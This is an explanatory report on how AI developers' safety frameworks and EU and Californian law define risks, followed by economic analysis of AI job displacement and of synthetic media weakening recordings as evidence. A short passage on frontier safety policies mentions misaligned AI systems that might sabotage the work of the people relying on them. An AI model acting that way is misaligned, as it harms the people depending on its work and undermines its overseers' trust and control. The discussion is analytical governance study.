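The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion, which the first version had covered. Under that version, a model would have reached the Critical threshold for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside the framework. It prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports standards for labelling where digital content came from. OpenAI says it made the change because persuasion does not fit its criteria for severe harm and because many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

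The commentator thezvi rejects this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility, and he points to how extreme the old Critical threshold was. He is surely right about that. If a model could talk almost anyone into anything, its developer would have good reason to withhold it, whatever schools or election officials were doing. OpenAI's argument fits milder effects better, such as millions of users gradually adopting a chatbot's views, where no single conversation does much harm. The old threshold would not have covered those effects either.

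The danger has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules, which lists "harmful manipulation" among four categories of systemic risk. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and defines capability levels only for the other three. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests beforehand. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, all of which involve someone who sets out to manipulate people. The rules have therefore led OpenAI to consider more risks, but mainly risks of misuse.

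Google DeepMind treats manipulation similarly. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has a threshold for harmful manipulation but places it under misuse.

### Thresholds that need no malicious user

Capability thresholds cover more than misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all also cover misalignment or automated AI research, neither of which requires a user who means harm. OpenAI considers malicious users and misaligned models separately when it plans safeguards. It also tracks AI self-improvement, and would count a model as Critical if, for example, the model could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

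Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. A third covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which might sabotage the work of the people relying on them. A fourth covers automated research in fields where sudden progress could upset the balance of power between countries.

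Misalignment falls outside harm from intended operation, because a model that sabotages its developer's work is not doing what the developer wants. But a model that speeds up AI research may meet its specification and serve only well-meaning scientists. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks would then appear faster than its oversight practices could handle, and it has a threshold for this danger. Capability thresholds can therefore, in principle, cover harm from systems that work as intended.

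Anthropic's threshold for automated research resembles a test for job loss. The company's models can reach it by becoming able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. But the measures Anthropic recommends at this point are meant to stop attackers from stealing a model, users or employees from abusing it, and the model itself from pursuing dangerous goals. None of them concerns the researchers' jobs, or jobs elsewhere that the same model could presumably do.

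Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An economic collapse might meet that description, but no threshold covers one. Anthropic says other risks matter too, but leaves them to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, which are weaker tools for addressing societal harms. A usage policy restricts what customers may do with a model, and an AI company is unlikely to forbid ordinary uses such as processing invoices. Research can measure how a model affects society, but Anthropic has not tied the release of its models to the results the way it ties safeguards to its thresholds.

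### Systemic risk in European and Californian law

The EU AI Act starts from a broader idea of danger than the companies do. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this risk as one that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale. The effect on the market can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

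Harm to "society as a whole" could easily include mass unemployment. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, makes this a little more concrete. Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

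The Code also gives developers a wider list of examples to consider when they look for further systemic risks. The list includes the concentration of power and risks to economic security, both of which could arise from systems that work as intended. A signatory that identified mass job loss as a systemic risk would have to assess it.

The legal test requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which makes it less likely to cover these harms. If a cheap, older model can process invoices, the danger to clerks is not specific to the most capable models, however many clerks lose their jobs. The same applies to software that imitates voices, which does not need a leading model. Job loss is more likely to qualify if it comes from agents that can run a whole department and that only the most advanced models can power. But the case for including it would weaken as cheaper models gained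 the same abilities, while the number of people out of work might still be rising. The test therefore suits dangers that appear first in the most advanced models better than those that grow as a technology becomes common.

Signatories also decide which further risks to consider. OpenAI, which describes itself as the first US company to sign the Code, covers only the four specified risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its compliance. The longer list has therefore had no visible effect in OpenAI's case, though the summary may leave out some of the company's analysis and other signatories may have gone further.

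California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, addresses "catastrophic risk". OpenAI uses one definition to cover both this and the European concept. That definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of property damage or losses "arising from a single incident". The figures and the single-incident condition appear to come from the Californian law. If so, the law's damage threshold is far lower than that of OpenAI's own framework, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, but the law is still much less likely than the framework to cover mass job loss. When a thousand firms each dismiss ten people over two years, there is no single incident, and lost wages are hardly property damage. The condition would also exclude most other gradual harms, such as a general loss of confidence in recordings, however large the total damage.

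### Would it help to withhold a model?

The developers have a reasonable case for keeping thresholds narrow. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, and OpenAI explains in the framework itself that a high bar gives the most severe dangers attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to focus on its central measures against catastrophe rather than cover every obligation the company has. A team that must check a model for help with biological weapons in the weeks before a release has little time to forecast unemployment, and its forecast would probably be poor.

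Developers also have more control over some dangers than others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) traces misuse and loss of control to developers' choices, such as which safeguards they add and how carefully they train a model. Employment depends much more on the choices of customers and governments. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of its safety strategy.

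This division of labour works only if someone else does the remaining work. OpenAI's proposals on jobs are requests to policymakers, who may ignore them, so there is no equivalent for harm to employment of a developer's promise to act on a test result. OpenAI also earns money when employers adopt its models. The proposals may still be sincere, and some, such as tax reform, might cost the company money.

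But a similar promise might not do much good. OpenAI's listed safeguards against malicious users include refusing harmful requests, monitoring for abuse and giving access only to trusted customers. Against a misaligned model, it relies on training, oversight and restricted permissions. None of these would protect the clerks whose employer buys invoice software, because a request to check an invoice is harmless, the employer is trustworthy and the model works as intended. To protect them, the developer would have to withhold the model, or at least its ability to do their work.

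Developers do sometimes withhold models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. A developer can improve those measures itself, whereas a pause to protect jobs would mainly give governments time to extend unemployment insurance or pay for retraining, and if they did nothing, the same people would lose their jobs a year later.

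Withholding also works badly when only one company does it. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that promise because, it says, if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The difficulty is greater for job loss than for weapons. A company that wants to automate its accounts can buy another developer's model, or use one already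 on the market, and has no reason to hide what it is doing.

Even if every developer agreed to withhold an AI system, the public would lose everything else it could do. In the model of a thousand firms, the best outcome was for about a third of them to adopt the system. A decision about release cannot produce that result because it applies to all potential customers at once. A tax or a limit on particular uses could come closer.

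A threshold can trigger other responses, though, and some already do. OpenAI promises to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level for biology, and also to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying threat pathways for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. A developer could make a similar commitment on employment by agreeing to give the government its test results before release if they showed that a new model could do most of the work of a large occupation at a lower cost than people do. The developer would not need to forecast how many jobs would disappear, and the government would have some warning before employers began to use the model.

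## How automation displaces workers, and what the job data show

Whether employers who buy such a model end up with fewer staff depends on more than what the model can do. Economists often approach the question through a framework that Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019. They treat production as a collection of tasks, each of which falls to either people or machines. New technology then changes the demand for labour in three ways:

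- The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did.
- The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when automation makes output cheaper, customers buy more, and the tasks that still need people expand.
- The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

### The same automation can cut jobs or add them

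Suppose a group of competing firms processes 10,000 orders a month. Each order takes ten tasks, a person does each task for $1, and competition keeps the price at cost. An order then costs the customer $10, and the firms need 100,000 human tasks a month. AI then takes over five of the ten tasks. If sales stayed the same, the number of human tasks would fall to 50,000 a month, and this fall is the displacement effect on its own.

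But a lower price brings in more orders. Let the number of orders depend on the price *p* as follows, so that a price cut of 1 percent brings about 2 percent more orders:

orders = 10,000 × (10/*p*)²

| Case | AI cost per task | Price per order | Orders | Human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | none | $10.00 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Expensive AI | $0.60 | $8.00 | 15,625 | 78,125 |
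| Cheap AI | $0.25 | $6.25 | 25,600 | 128,000 |
| Cheap AI, but customers spend a fixed total | $0.25 | $6.25 | 16,000 | 80,000 |

AI does the same five tasks at every price. At 60 cents a task, demand for human work falls by 22 percent, and at 25 cents it rises by 28 percent. Demand for human work stays the same at about 41 cents, where orders double. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person therefore threatens jobs more than a very cheap one, because it displaces just as many people but does little to increase sales. Economists call automation of this kind "so-so" automation.

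The last row shows how much employment depends on customers' spending. If customers spend a fixed total on orders, employment falls however cheap the AI is, because some of that money now pays for AI. Firms' pricing matters too, since orders would not rise at all if firms left the price at $10 and kept the savings as profit.

Labour's share of spending falls from 100 percent to 62.5 percent with expensive AI and 80 percent with cheap AI, even though cheap AI can increase employment. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's general result that automation always reduces labour's share of value added but only sometimes reduces the demand for labour. New tasks raise both. If the firms in the last row began to sell a new service that required 20,000 human tasks a month, they would need as many people as before.

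The example leaves out what customers do with the money they save. If they ordered no more than before, AI at 25 cents a task would save them $37,500 a month, and some of what they bought with it would provide work for other people. Those jobs might be in another town, though, or require different skills.

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their framework to data on US industries and attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. The period they studied ended before generative AI, which may cost much less than the prices in the example. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms' spending, finds that the firms most exposed to AI replace a dollar of labour with 3 cents of AI. At 3 cents a task, the number of human tasks in the example would rise by 89 percent if customers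 responded to the price as in the formula, and fall by half if nobody ordered more. The study notes that substitution within firms does not show that total demand for labour falls, because demand for people who deploy and maintain AI might grow faster.

A job also combines many tasks that an employer may be unable to separate. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said ten years earlier that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. AI has since become common in medical imaging, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 products with regulatory clearance. Yet radiologists are in short supply, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. An ageing population explains part of the demand for radiologists. Besides reading scans, they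 also check them against a patient's history, decide how urgent a finding is, and sign the report.

### Why the loss can appear as people never hired

A firm can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. If a fifth of its clerks quit each year, a firm with 100 clerks that stops hiring will have 80 after one year and 64 after two. This saves severance pay and upsets the remaining staff less than layoffs would. The people who lose out are those the firm would otherwise have hired, many of whom are young.

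AI may also replace more of what beginners offer an employer than of what experienced workers offer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI substitutes best for codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements the tacit knowledge they pick up through practice. New graduates have little tacit knowledge, so most of what they offer is codified. Employers can respond by asking for more experience. In a paper from the labour economics institute IZA, Westby and co-authors found that experience requirements rose mainly because employers asked for more within the same job titles, and less because they changed which jobs they advertised.

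Official statistics are poor at detecting such losses. Atkinson and Yamco explain in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that the US Current Population Survey records an unemployed person's occupation as their most recent one. An unemployed computer science graduate who has only ever waited tables is therefore counted as a waiter, even if AI is the reason nobody hired them as a programmer.

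Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas looked at how people move in and out of work. Young people in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to go from a job into unemployment. Once unemployed, they found work at about the same rate as other groups. The difference was among young people entering the labour force. From November 2023, the share of these entrants who found work in the most exposed occupations in their first month fell by more than 3 percentage points.

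People who are not hired rarely learn when AI was the reason, and employers do not have to record it. This is partly why job loss is hard to find in records of AI incidents.

### What payroll and government records show

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, monthly from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then divide them into five groups from least to most exposed.

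The job data show no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed work was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the adjustment came through less hiring of young people, and base pay changed little.

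The 19 percent figure is a gap in employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young people's jobs that AI destroyed. Suppose that 100 young people work in an exposed occupation and 100 in a less exposed one, and ten move from the first to the second. Employment would then be 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, although everybody still had a job. Such moves may explain some of the real gap, but probably not all of it, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 percent while it grew in every older age group.

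Several results suggest that AI is a cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to complement their own work. The gap persists after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, and after adjusting for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

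Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive, and give three main reasons for caution:

- **Education.** The gap shrinks when they account for the level of education in each occupation. Something else may have hurt young graduates, or education may be the very channel through which AI acts, since it teaches codified knowledge.
- **Earlier trends.** More and less exposed occupations had already begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Against this, the relative position of exposed work had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later decline is more than a return to normal.
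- **Sample.** The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample contains too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations, and job titles were missing for about 30 percent of it before the researchers filled in what they could.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the revision, adds that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. These estimates matter because they separate a fall in demand for young workers from trouble at the firms that employ them.

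Government records are not limited to ADP's customers. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses administrative data that match employers with employees, and compares industries within states. After statistical adjustment, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of these industries most exposed to AI fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was again a drop in hiring. The pattern holds across most sectors. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to monetary policy.

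The timing of the hiring drop in Tucker's results supports the AI explanation less than it first seems to. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when few employers could have automated much with it. Employers may have hired less because they expected to automate work later, or something else may have changed at about the same time. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

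Another Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), classifies people by what they studied, so a graduate working as a waiter is still counted under their major. For new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, the education analyst Hill (2026) thinks that these findings strengthen the case for AI's role, but that the correction in technology hiring is still part of the explanation. This is a fair reading, because a slump in hiring by technology companies would hit computer science graduates hard even if no AI could write code.

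### Why careful studies disagree

Other studies find no effect on employment, or even an increase. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, published an analysis on October 14, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow AI's arrival.

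This is compatible with a real decline among young workers, because people aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9 percent of the US labour force. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if every job they lost in the most exposed occupations had turned into unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025. A study of the whole workforce could easily miss so small a change among everything else that affects the economy.

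Studies also differ in what they compare. The payroll study and Tucker's compare kinds of work by how much of the work AI could do. This counts lost jobs whether or not a particular employer uses AI, but it also picks up anything else that affects the same kinds of work. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) instead compares firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. It uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and infers adoption from advertisements for work that involves generative AI. Since firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, it compares the foreign affiliates of adopting companies with similar affiliates elsewhere.

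The share of junior staff fell in the adopters' affiliates, as the American results would suggest, but mainly because senior employment grew. Total employment may have risen a little. For example, if an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires ten more seniors, the junior share drops from 40 to about 36 percent without any junior losing a job. The share drops by about the same amount if the office instead loses six juniors.

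Comparing firms can also mislead, because a company that adopts AI may grow by taking business from a rival, which then cuts its staff. The adopter's employment rises even if total employment falls. Affiliates of adopting companies could therefore keep their junior staff while young people across the economy found fewer openings.

The largest estimate depends most on the choice of baseline. RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes RAISE US as a nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

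*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates the shortfall in white-collar jobs by extending the trend from 2005 to 2019. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. If growth since 2019 would have been a quarter of a percentage point lower each year anyway, the expected number would fall by nearly 600,000, more than a third of the gap. Two other figures do not depend on a trend: white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the missing workers were never hired, and higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed to the gap.

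Studies disagree about whether employment or pay has adjusted. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily. The payroll study finds nearly the reverse, with a fall in employment among workers in their early twenties and little change in base pay. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, measure exposure by use of Anthropic's Claude and compare whole occupations, so their averages could hide a fall in employment among young workers. That does not explain why the two studies differ on pay, and the conflict remains unresolved.

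### How fast ability is moving

All these studies measure the effects of AI that was weaker than today's. The payroll data end in June 2026, and the international sample and the government records also reflect decisions employers made with earlier tools. A test of what AI can do now gives a rough idea of what employers can try next.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, on 240 projects. Freelancers had already done most of these projects for pay. They include product design, architecture, game development and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent gets the same brief and files as the professional did. Trained evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work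 as at least as good.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3 percent, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model that achieved it. The page lists 17.9 percent for that model's predecessor and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so much of the gain came with a single model.

This does not mean that AI can replace 41 percent of freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require contact with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance platform. The evaluators could also compare the AI's work with a professional's version, which an ordinary client would not have. If an agent fails on most projects, the client has to find out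 which ones it got right, and may need a professional to check.

For this reason, employment may change less smoothly than the scores do. As with the invoice software, the people who check the work may keep their jobs until errors become rare. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent could have had little effect on jobs, while a later rise from 80 to 98 percent could have a large effect.

Past forecasts of mass unemployment have a poor record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Chicago Booth Review compares this with a 1965 prediction by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years. Simon overestimated what machines would be able to do. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a better warning for today, because the technology largely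 arrived and demand for radiologists grew anyway. But radiology is only one occupation, and its rising demand is weak evidence about the prospects of translators or bookkeepers.

### When displacement is a harm

Losing a job usually harms the worker, but society can still benefit. Economists often judge whether it does by the compensation principle, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under this principle, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off.

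In the example of the order-processing firms, suppose that AI does half the tasks at 25 cents each and that customers order no more than before. Customers save $37,500 a month, and the people who did those tasks lose $50,000 in pay. If those workers quickly find other work at 80 percent of their old pay, they lose only $10,000, and customers could compensate them fully and still keep $27,500. If they recover only 20 percent, they lose $40,000, which is more than customers save. Customers could compensate the workers and still come out ahead only if the workers recover more than a quarter of their old pay. The case for automation therefore depends on how soon displaced workers find new work and how much it pays.

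People who gain from automation usually do not compensate those who lose, even when they could. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research showing that people who lose their jobs have large and lasting losses of earnings. People who were never hired are in a worse position, because unemployment insurance generally requires a record of past work. A graduate who starts on 13 percent lower pay also has no way to claim compensation for the difference.

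Defenders of automation can answer that compensation does not have to follow every change. In 1589, Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for the first knitting machine because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggars. If every ruler had done the same, everyone today would be much poorer, including people whose jobs are now at risk. Over a lifetime, a person may lose from one innovation and gain from many others. This argument is strong when losses are modest and fall on different people each time. It is weaker if AI displaces workers in one office occupation after another, so that people who retrain are displaced again, and it is also weaker for people whose careers never recover.

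Another defence of automation is that nobody has a right to a customer's money. A restaurant that loses diners to a better one across the street suffers no injustice, and the same may be true of a clerk whose work a machine does more cheaply. But displaced clerks are harmed even if nobody owes them anything, as are young people who would have had better careers without AI. The main disagreement is over whether this harm is a reason to slow automation or only a reason to share its gains.

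Money may not replace everything a job provides. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic policy adviser to three US presidents, who wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He argues that workers in a tight labour market have more choices and can demand better conditions. People who lose their place in the economy may also lose skills and political influence, which a monthly payment would not restore.

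### Firms that automate more than is good for them

The compensation principle assumes that somebody gains. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe conditions in which firms automate so much that they hurt their own profits as well as their workers. In the earlier example of a thousand firms, each would adopt a harmful system even if the firms together bore the whole cost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that firms could bear such a cost because workers are also customers.

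Their model is easiest to follow with numbers. Seven identical firms pay each worker a wage of 1, and AI can do a worker's task for 0.30, which saves 0.70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Someone who loses a job replaces 30 percent of the lost pay, so the industry loses

ℓ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.35

in sales for each displaced worker. The seven firms share this loss equally. The firm that replaced the worker therefore loses only 0.05 in sales, and its rivals lose the other 0.30.

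Some tasks are harder to automate than others. If a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs an extra α to integrate. A firm acting alone continues until the saving no longer covers the costs it bears itself:

0.70 − 0.05 − α = 0, so α = 0.65

If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

0.70 − 0.35 − α = 0, so α = 0.35

| | No automation | Firms decide together | Firms compete |
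|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in each firm's profit, as a share of its original wage bill | 0 | +6.1% | +1.6% |
| Change in workers' income | 0 | −24.5% | −45.5% |

Competition leaves each firm with about a quarter of the extra profit it could have had, and workers with a much larger loss. Each firm can foresee this but has no reason to automate less, because it would give up savings while its rivals' layoffs still reduced its sales. A promise among the firms to automate less would fail because each would gain by breaking it. More competitors make the problem worse, since each then bears a smaller part of the lost sales. With a very large number of firms, the share automated rises to 70 percent, twice the 35 percent that would be best for them jointly and that a monopolist would choose.

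In the most extreme version, all tasks are equally easy to automate, and the industry loses more in sales from each displaced worker than the firm saves by replacing that worker. Every firm then replaces its entire workforce and earns less than if none had automated.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that lost wages mean lost spending. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that the problem remains. In practice, though, a central bank could counter a general shortage of spending by cutting interest rates. A more basic problem is that firms in the basic model produce the same amount however much they automate, so when spending falls, prices fall too, and buyers get the same goods for less. The model adds up wages and profits in money and does not count this benefit, so its conclusion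 that everyone loses is too strong. It does show convincingly that firms that each act sensibly can together damage their own market.

Other economists assume no loss of sales and still conclude that firms automate too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe work by Beraja and Zorzi in which displaced workers cannot borrow enough to support themselves while they look for new jobs. A firm ignores this hardship when it decides to automate, so the result is inefficient even if the firm has no competitors. The argument applies to any displaced worker without savings, including one who will eventually find a better job.

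In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, whether firms automate too fast or too slowly also depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, they would spend more, but each firm would ignore most of the benefit to its rivals and automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, given the record of lasting losses after past layoffs. So far, however, American payroll data show that total employment is still growing, and they show nothing like the collapse in workers' income that the model would require.

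## How realistic synthetic media weaken recordings as evidence

When software can produce a convincing recording of nearly anything, people can learn less from genuine recordings, even if nobody has tried to deceive them. This harm leaves almost no trace, whereas pay lost to automation shows up in payroll data.

### What a clip is worth

A recording is evidence of an event because such recordings appear far more often when the event happened than when it did not. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If E is the event and C is a convincing clip of it, someone who has seen the clip should believe in the event with probability

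P(E | C) = P(C | E) P(E) / [P(C | E) P(E) + P(C | not E) P(not E)]

Suppose 10 percent of rumours that a politician insulted voters at a private dinner are true, and a guest's clip turns up for half of the true ones. Of 1,000 such rumours, 100 are true, and 50 of those come with a genuine clip. The value of a clip as evidence depends on how many of the 900 false rumours also come with one.

| How often a convincing clip appears without the event | Genuine clips | Clips of things that never happened | Chance that a clip shows a real event |
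|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.9 | 98% |
| 1% | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 53% |

A guest who really filmed an insult has the same footage in every row, but in the last row the chance that such a clip is real is only slightly above 50 percent. The philosopher Don Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, describes this loss as a fall in the amount of information that videos carry. Viewers who know about the change will doubt many real clips, and those who remain 98 percent confident in clips will be wrong about nearly half of them.

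### Convincing clips without a deceiver

People other than forgers also make realistic synthetic clips. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) lists everyday uses of AI voices, including advertisements, audiobooks, podcasts and speech devices for people who have lost their voice. It also reports that cloned voices can sound as real as human ones. Political satire and dramatization use the same tools. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes a *Daily Show* spoof with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice, and a Republican ad depicting the country's future if voters re-elected him. The ad was labeled "Built entirely with AI imagery" in small type.

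Audiences rely on context to understand such material, for example the programme it belongs to, a caption or a line in the corner of the screen, but copies often lose that context. Somebody extracts the funniest ten seconds, a friend forwards them without the caption, and a stranger sees a politician saying something outrageous. Suppose comedians, advertisers and film-makers produce a realistic clip for one in ten of the false rumours above, and half of those clips circulate without their context. Then, even without any forgers, 5 percent of the rumours would have a realistic clip circulating without context, which is the figure in the table. If forgers raised that to 5.1 percent, catching every one of them would barely increase a clip's value as evidence.

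People can share synthetic clips without knowing that they are synthetic. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday health, nature and entertainment scenes, half of them made with AI tools such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Participants classified 62.5 percent of the clips correctly. Overconfident participants were more likely to call clips human-made and more willing to send them to family or friends. This finding is a correlation, and the study measured what participants said they would share, not what they actually shared. Their average willingness to share was low, at 2.4 on a seven-point scale.

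The damage also depends on what the recording shows. Few people make satire about an ordinary landlord, so a tenant's recording of a landlord's threat may be nearly as good evidence as it was before synthetic media, unless the tenant has a reason to fake one. Recordings of presidents, floods and wild animals lose much more of their value as evidence.

### How well people and software tell the difference

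Viewers could escape the problem if they could recognise generated clips by looking closely. Recent experiments suggest that this helps only a little.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played 300 listeners a mix of real speech and clones made with commercial software, and asked which was which. In a second experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. They mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time, but rarely confused two different people with similar voices.

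*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 87 viewers on 36 film, historical and nature clips. Viewers recognised only 43 percent of the clips generated from text alone as AI-made, and they mistook real nature footage for AI about half the time. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports 20 reviewers' judgements of crisis footage. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on five-second silent clips of one person speaking, from seven recent generators.

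| Study | Material | Generated clips recognised | Real clips recognised | Factor by which a verdict of "real" raises the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 60.8% | 67.4% | 1.7 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history, nature | about 57% | 64% | 1.5 |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis events | 60.3% | 71.9% | 2.1 |
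| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking | 52.6% | 76.0% | 1.6 |

The last column divides the share of real clips that people call real by the share of generated clips that they call real. A factor of 1 would mean that their verdict gives no information about whether a clip is real. In the rumour example, a viewer as skilled as Shykula and colleagues' volunteers who judges a clip genuine should raise their estimate of the chance that it shows a real event from 53 to 64 percent. If that viewer judges the clip fake, the chance is still one in three.

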